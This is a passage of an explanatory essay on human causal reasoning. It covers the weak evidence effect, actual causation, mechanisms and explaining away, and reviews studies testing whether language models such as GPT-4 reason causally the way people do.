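Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, offer a different explanation. If a lawyer who wants to win produces only a weak argument, the jury can reasonably conclude that there wasn't a better one. They tested this with a game in which a contestant sees five sticks, reveals one, and wins if the judge decides that the sticks are long on average. Of 723 people, 485 expected the contestant to show the longest stick. When these people saw a stick only slightly longer than the midpoint, their average belief that the sticks were long fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The average for the other 238, who had not expected the longest stick, stayed at 50.1.

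One stick doesn't cause the others to be long or short, so neglect of alternative causes can't explain the result of the game. The game shows that weak evidence can backfire for a good reason. That reason may also apply to the election study, if readers assumed that the experimenters had picked their best fact. But it doesn't explain why the practitioners ignored other causes, since they had no advocate to distrust.

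### Which rock broke the bottle?

The judgments so far concern how likely something is, but people also ask what actually caused a particular event. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Almost everyone would say Suzy broke the bottle. But if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so the simplest counterfactual test implies that she didn't cause the break.

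Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl repaired the test by putting more of the event into the model. They add a variable for whether each rock hits:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

In Halpern's later simplification of the definition, we can hold some facts as they actually were while imagining that the suspected cause didn't happen. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because the bottle breaks whatever he does as long as Suzy throws.

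The repair works because the added variables describe the physical process by which one rock reached the bottle and the other did not. Without them, the model contains only two throws and a broken bottle, so Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Whoever draws the network must already know about the process to get the right answer.

In 2011, Clare Walsh and Sloman published six experiments on whether the process connecting a cause to its effect matters to people in its own right. If a boy kicks a ball towards a window and a girl in its path steps aside, the window breaking depends on both of them, but only the boy is connected to the window by a continuous physical process. People were more willing to say "caused" in cases with such a connection than in cases without one. For "prevented", they accepted either interrupting a process or simply making a difference to the outcome, so preventing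 something is not quite the same as causing it not to happen.

A theory based only on physical processes cannot explain causation by omission. When a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die, nothing passes from the gardener to the plants, yet people readily say that the neglect killed them. Dependence explains this judgement, since the plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them. But they would also have lived if the neighbour had, and few people blame the neighbour, so the explanation also needs some idea of whose job it was to water them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that no agreed account, psychological or formal, yet handles all the difficult cases of actual causation.

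### How much people know about mechanisms

Mechanisms matter to people, but people understand them much less well than they think, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University showed in 2002. Sloman describes their method in *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Gareth Cook. People rated their understanding of everyday objects such as zippers and toilets, typically near the middle of a seven-point scale. They then tried to explain how the objects work, mostly failed, and lowered their ratings. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

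Fernbach, Sloman and two colleagues extended the method to political policies in 2013. Explaining step by step how a policy would work lowered people's ratings of their own understanding and made their positions less extreme, whereas listing reasons for a position did not. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, explaining still made people less confident that they understood the policies, but it didn't moderate their views.

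Sloman and Fernbach built *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017) on findings like these. They argue that people fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's, because in daily life access to knowledge usually matters more than where it is. For example, a driver with a good mechanic doesn't need to understand the gearbox.

This is a problem for the claim that people reason with mechanisms, but doesn't refute it. One theory that Johnson and Ahn review holds that people represent a mechanism as a placeholder, a belief that some process connects cause and effect, without the details. Such a belief would be enough to explain Park and Sloman's findings. A person can judge that smoking harms lungs and blood vessels in the same way without knowing how, but would need to know more to imagine the process unfolding.

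### Mechanism, narrative and mental simulation

Sloman and Lagnado propose that mechanism, mental simulation and narrative are linked. In their account, a mental simulation represents a mechanism unfolding over time, and when several people are involved, the simulations combine into a narrative.

Of the things the account leaves out, mechanism has the strongest experimental support. Johnson and Ahn describe a 1995 study by Ahn and colleagues that tested whether mechanisms simply give people more information about which things occur together. One group rated how strongly a mechanism, such as "John does not know how to drive", implied that John was more likely than others to have an accident. New participants then received either the mechanism or the equivalent statistical fact, and were much more inclined to blame the stated cause when they had the mechanism.

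People also use timing to judge causes, but an arrow from cause to effect does not by itself represent how long the effect should take. In experiments by Marc Buehner and a colleague, a ball rolled down a ramp hidden from view. When people believed that the ramp was shallow, and the ball therefore slow, a longer delay made them more confident that the ball had caused the effect.

The encyclopedia cites eye-tracking evidence for simulation. When people judge whether one ball caused another to go where it did, they look along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. Simulation could also explain the asymmetry between prediction and diagnosis. Someone making a prediction can start from the cause in the question and simulate what follows without thinking of anything else, while a diagnosis requires comparing that cause with others. Fernbach and colleagues suggested this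 explanation in 2010, though their experiments measured only the final judgments.

The evidence for narrative comes mostly from law. Jurors seem to fit the trial evidence into a causal story and base their verdict on that story, but according to the encyclopedia, few studies have examined how well these stories match correct causal inference.

One can fit each of these findings into a larger network by adding a hidden disabling factor, a variable for each rock's impact, or a series of time steps for the rolling ball. This flexibility makes the networks a good language for stating theories. It also means that almost no pattern of judgments could refute the general claim that people use them, since a network with enough arrows can represent any set of probabilities. A test can refute only a specific network chosen before the results are in. Park and Sloman's work meets that standard better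 than most, because they varied the mechanisms themselves instead of adding a hidden factor afterwards to explain a surprising result.

Simulation is at least as hard to define precisely. According to the encyclopedia, people make characteristic errors about physical events that seem incompatible with running a simulation. One reply is that people simulate only part of a scene to save effort, but unless the theory specifies which part, it can explain many errors after the fact. Computer models of intuitive physics define the simulation exactly for falling plates and colliding balls, but no agreed formal account covers the rest of causal thinking. It isn't clear, for example, what someone would picture when asked how interest rates affect the trade deficit.

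People still answer such questions. Rehder's students gave similar judgments whether the variables came from economics, meteorology or sociology, after reading only a short description of each link. For subjects like these, people more plausibly have in mind a small diagram of causes, which they use with a few shortcuts, than a simulation of the economy.

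## What would a machine need to reason about causes, and do language models have it?

A person who believes that interest rates affect the trade deficit got that belief from somewhere. A machine that acts in the world also has to get its causal beliefs from somewhere, and Judea Pearl has long argued that watching the world is not enough. His argument has three steps:

1. Acting well requires answers about interventions.
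2. Observations alone can leave those answers open, no matter how many there are.
3. A machine that acts well therefore needs something more than observations. Its designers can build in causal assumptions, it can run experiments, or it can take causal knowledge from people who already have it.

In *Turing Award Winner*, an interview on The Peterman Pod, Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. "How long do heavy smokers live?" is a question about association, and good records are enough to answer it. "How long would this man live if somebody made him smoke five packs a day?" is about an intervention. Counterfactuals are at the top. Suppose a man of 80 has smoked five packs a day and is still alert. Would he be as alert if he had never smoked? The answer has to take into account his good health, which is evidence about his metabolism. Pearl says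 that answering a question at any level requires assumptions from that level or a higher one.

The barometer log illustrates the second step, since it fitted two models with opposite predictions about the effect of pushing the needle. The first step is easier to doubt, because a machine might do well by repeating whatever worked before. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in 2024 that this strategy has limits. They considered an agent making a decision in an environment described by a causal Bayesian network. If the agent chooses nearly optimally across a large enough range of interventions on that environment, one can reconstruct the network, at least approximately, from its choices. A forecaster who bets well on storms whether or not somebody has tampered with the barometer must in effect know that the needle doesn't cause the storm. The proof assumes that the agent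 knows what has changed each time and that its decision affects only its own payoff. It doesn't show where the agent got its causal knowledge.

Pearl wrote in 2019 that machines' lack of causal understanding was "perhaps the biggest roadblock" to human-level intelligence (quoted in Vervoort and Nikolaev, *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 paper by Brenden Lake and three others for the view that causal reasoning is a core part of intelligence.

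### What a language model can get from text

Language models might still be able to reason about causes, because they learn from text that contains a great deal of other people's causal knowledge, including the results of experiments. A model trained on reports of clinical trials has information about interventions even if it has never performed one.

Pearl now gives this reply himself. In the interview he explains that language models don't break the rule of the ladder, because their input is what physicians have already concluded about smokers, not raw data about smokers. He calls this input "assumptions-laden world models" written by people. The models' answers therefore reflect those authors' opinions, whether right or wrong.

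Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how young children learn, holds a similar view. She and three colleagues argued in *Science* that large models are a cultural and social technology and that people should stop thinking of them as intelligent agents, according to the podcast episode *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*. She has also compared them to the university library, according to Complexity's *What kind of intelligence is an LLM*. A library can contain everything anyone knows about smoking without being able to work out anything new. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, disagrees with her.

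Some early results fit the library picture. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which GPT models identified well-known causal relationships with up to 96% accuracy. In another 2023 test, described by Vervoort and Nikolaev, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models a list of correlations among up to six variables and asked which causal structure could have produced them. GPT-4 did no better than guessing. The models did well when the answer had already been written down somewhere, but badly when they had to derive it. Language models have improved enormously since then, so these two results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

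Pearl would prefer to test a system without giving it access to what people have written. He would give it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see what it discovers. He thinks today's language models would fail this test. He points out that a baby learns which toys make a noise by banging them, without information from the internet.

This standard is demanding, because if borrowed knowledge disqualifies a machine from reasoning about causes, it also disqualifies most people on most subjects. Somebody had to do the first experiments on smoking, but not everyone who reasons about smoking has to repeat them. Most people have causal beliefs about cancer because a doctor or a newspaper told them. Sloman and Fernbach make the same point about people's knowledge of zippers and toilets in their work on the knowledge illusion, though they weren't writing about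 language models.

Pearl doesn't think the gap is permanent either. He sees no obstacle to combining what language models do well with a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals, and he thinks the combination could reach human-level intelligence. When the interviewer asked whether robots that ran experiments and pooled the results might supply part of what is missing, he said "Sure." Language models are no longer limited to reading, because they can already run experiments of a kind when people let them operate a computer.

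### Sloman's own statements about AI

Sloman's best-known claim about AI rests on a different argument. In *The knowledge illusion*, an extract from their book, Sloman and Fernbach (2017) wrote that they did not see "any kind of superintelligence on the horizon". They argued that computers can't share intentionality, which means attending to the same things as other people and pursuing goals jointly with them. They thought a machine without that ability would never understand people well enough to outsmart them. They saw more promise in technology that connects people, such as the navigation app Waze, which pools reports from thousands of drivers.

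A machine could have an excellent causal model of the weather and share no goals with anyone, so the argument from shared intentionality is independent of Pearl's. The shared intentionality argument has done poorly as a forecast. By late 2026, language models do much of the work that used to require experts, and superintelligence is an active subject of planning and legislation. It is harder to say whether machines have acquired shared intentionality. A chatbot can keep track of a user's goal over a long task, but people may reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to sharing it.

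Some years after the book, Sloman sounded more impressed with AI. He told Reynolds, in the interview *Living in a Vacuum of Ignorance*, that generative AI had given "the biggest insight" into how the mind works, the question he had pursued for decades, though it was "not the full story". He was less worried than many people about relying on advice from machines, because he thought the advice people give is at least as mysterious and researchers can probe a machine in ways they can't probe a person. Neither the interview nor the 2017 extract addresses whether language models reason causally.

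### What makes a mop a mop

Other researchers have used Sloman's experiments to test language models. In 2004, Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Sloman proposed that people understand household objects, such as mops, through a causal model. In this model, an object's history, meaning what its maker intended, determines its physical structure, and a user's goal determines what the user does with the object. The structure and the action jointly produce the outcome. If this is right, then by the Markov condition, history should matter little once people know the structure, and the goal should matter little once they know the action.

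In one of their stories, Jane wants to wipe up some water, so she ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds the object, decides it would be good for wiping up a spill, and presses the cloth against the water. Other versions each spoil one part of the story, such as the object's structure, which is spoiled by making the bundle from plastic bags. People rated on a seven-point scale whether John probably wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was the right name. Similar stories involved a pencil and a whistle.

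Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick, computer scientists at Sloman's own university, gave the same stories to three language models that are now obsolete. Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, report how far each change lowered the average ratings:

| Part of the story spoiled | Outcome likely? People | Outcome likely? GPT-4 | Right name? People | Right name? GPT-4 |
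|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

People's ratings and GPT-4's both followed the theory on the question about the outcome. On the question about the name, structure affected people's ratings far more than anything else did, which the theory had not predicted, and GPT-4's ratings departed from the theory in the same way. Across all three questions, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92.

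GPT-3 and the open model Falcon-40B did worse, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.74 on the same scale. Falcon's results also show that a single experiment can be misleading. In the first experiment, it ranked structure above history and action above goal every time. A second experiment spoiled the history and the goal together, which should lower ratings more than spoiling either one alone. People, GPT-4 and even GPT-3 showed this effect, but Falcon did not.

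### Two causes of one effect

A more recent series of studies uses questions that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann had asked 48 New York University students. The students read, for example, that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. They then answered eleven kinds of question about how likely one of the three variables was, given information about the others. The students had no probabilities to work from, so no single number is correct. But the causal structure implies that the two causes are independent, so learning about one should not change the estimate of the other. Once the effect is known to have occurred, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely, which is called explaining away.

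The students' answers violated the Markov condition and showed only weak explaining away. Dettki and colleagues tried the questions on four language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, which is the opposite of explaining away.

Explaining away had become normal by the time of *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), which found it in 27 of 30 sets of model answers. In 24 of them it was stronger than in the students' answers, where the presence of one cause lowered the rating of the other by only 9 points out of 100. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) then tested more than 20 models under eight conditions. Most of them explained away more strongly than the students and also treated the two causes as independent, as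 the Markov condition requires.

In half of the conditions, random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" replaced urbanization and the other variables. The general pattern remained, which is evidence against the simplest version of the library picture, because no text contains facts about u8jzPde0Ig. Irrelevant sentences had a larger effect, weakening explaining away in many models and making Markov violations more common. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. The students never saw the random strings, so we don't know how people would have handled them.

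It is tempting to conclude that the models simply reason better than the students. For explaining away, that doesn't follow. Suppose each cause is present half the time, a cause that is present brings about the effect with probability *m*, and unmentioned factors bring it about with probability *b*. These all work independently, so

P(effect | one cause) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m),

P(effect | both causes) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)².

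One reasoner assumes that the stated causes always work and that there are no others (*m* = 1, *b* = 0). If the effect has occurred and the second cause is absent, the first must be present. If the second cause is present, it accounts for the effect, and the probability of the first is 50 percentage points lower, back at 0.50.

Another reasoner thinks that each stated cause works only half the time (*m* = 0.5) and that something unmentioned produces the effect 40% of the time (*b* = 0.4). For this reasoner,

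P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) = 0.64,

P(first cause | effect, second cause present) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.70) = 0.55.

The drop is now 9 points, as it was for the students. Both reasoners follow the rules of the network perfectly. They make different assumptions about how much the description left out, which the instructions didn't specify.

Dettki and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers in 2026 and found that most models were closer than the students to the reasoner who treats the description as complete. The students allowed more for unmentioned factors, similar to the hidden disablers in Park and Sloman's explanation. Treating the description as complete is right for a logic puzzle, but it is risky in a hospital because a patient's illness may have a cause that the description omits.

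The students' violations of the Markov condition are harder to justify, because no values of *m* and *b* would produce them. Most of the models did better here, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, which Dettki and colleagues suspect drew their answers towards the middle.

### Interventions and rival causes

Questions about what happened to be present are on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder. Kasetty and colleagues tested the next level by giving models causal relations, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and describing an intervention on one of the variables. They then asked whether one variable could still affect another. If somebody fixes B, A can no longer affect C, but B still can. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly about the system before the intervention.

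When Kasetty and colleagues used random letters as variable names, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100% on each of eight combinations of causal structure and intervention, whereas LLaMA-2 scored between 16% and 69%. They also tested the models on real causal relationships that the models had probably memorised, and described interventions that broke those relationships. The GPT models did about as well overall as with random letters, so they weren't relying only on memorised facts. An earlier model, GPT-3, had done badly on a different test of interventions in 2023.

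These questions test whether a model deletes the right arrows, which is half of what the do operator does. They don't test whether it can find the arrows by intervening, as the students in Lagnado and Sloman's rocket experiment tried to do. Each question had only fifteen sets of names, so small differences between the GPT models mean little.

Vervoort and Nikolaev went on to test whether models could identify which event caused which. Their 25 problems include cases like that of Suzy, Billy and the bottle. The descriptions state only what would follow from what, so a model has to work out the cause. In early 2025, versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini correctly identified causes in cases that philosophers still argue about. The test was small, and many of the problems come from a well-known 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, which may have been in the models' training data.

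### What a pass shows

Musker and Pavlick warn against treating GPT-4's success with the mop as a sign of human-like thinking. Psychologists generally assume that people's answers to such questions draw on experience of a physical world in which people have goals. If a system trained only on text gives the same answers, the answers don't require that experience, and the original experiment is weaker evidence that people were using it. A failure is easier to interpret, because it suggests the model lacks at least part of what people use. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more generally that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

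Pearl's interview suggests that passing a test of causal reasoning would be more informative if the test used large systems of invented variables. He argues that a machine can't fake causal reasoning by storing the answers, because the number of possible questions grows too fast. Three variables can be joined by arrows, without loops, in only 25 ways, so a machine could handle every structure of that size with a short list of memorised rules. Five variables can be joined in 29,281 ways, and ten in about four billion billion. Pearl adds that a machine can get around this by taking its answers from the internet, but it can't do that when the variables are invented. It would be very hard to answer correctly about many different systems of ten invented variables without something that serves as a causal model.
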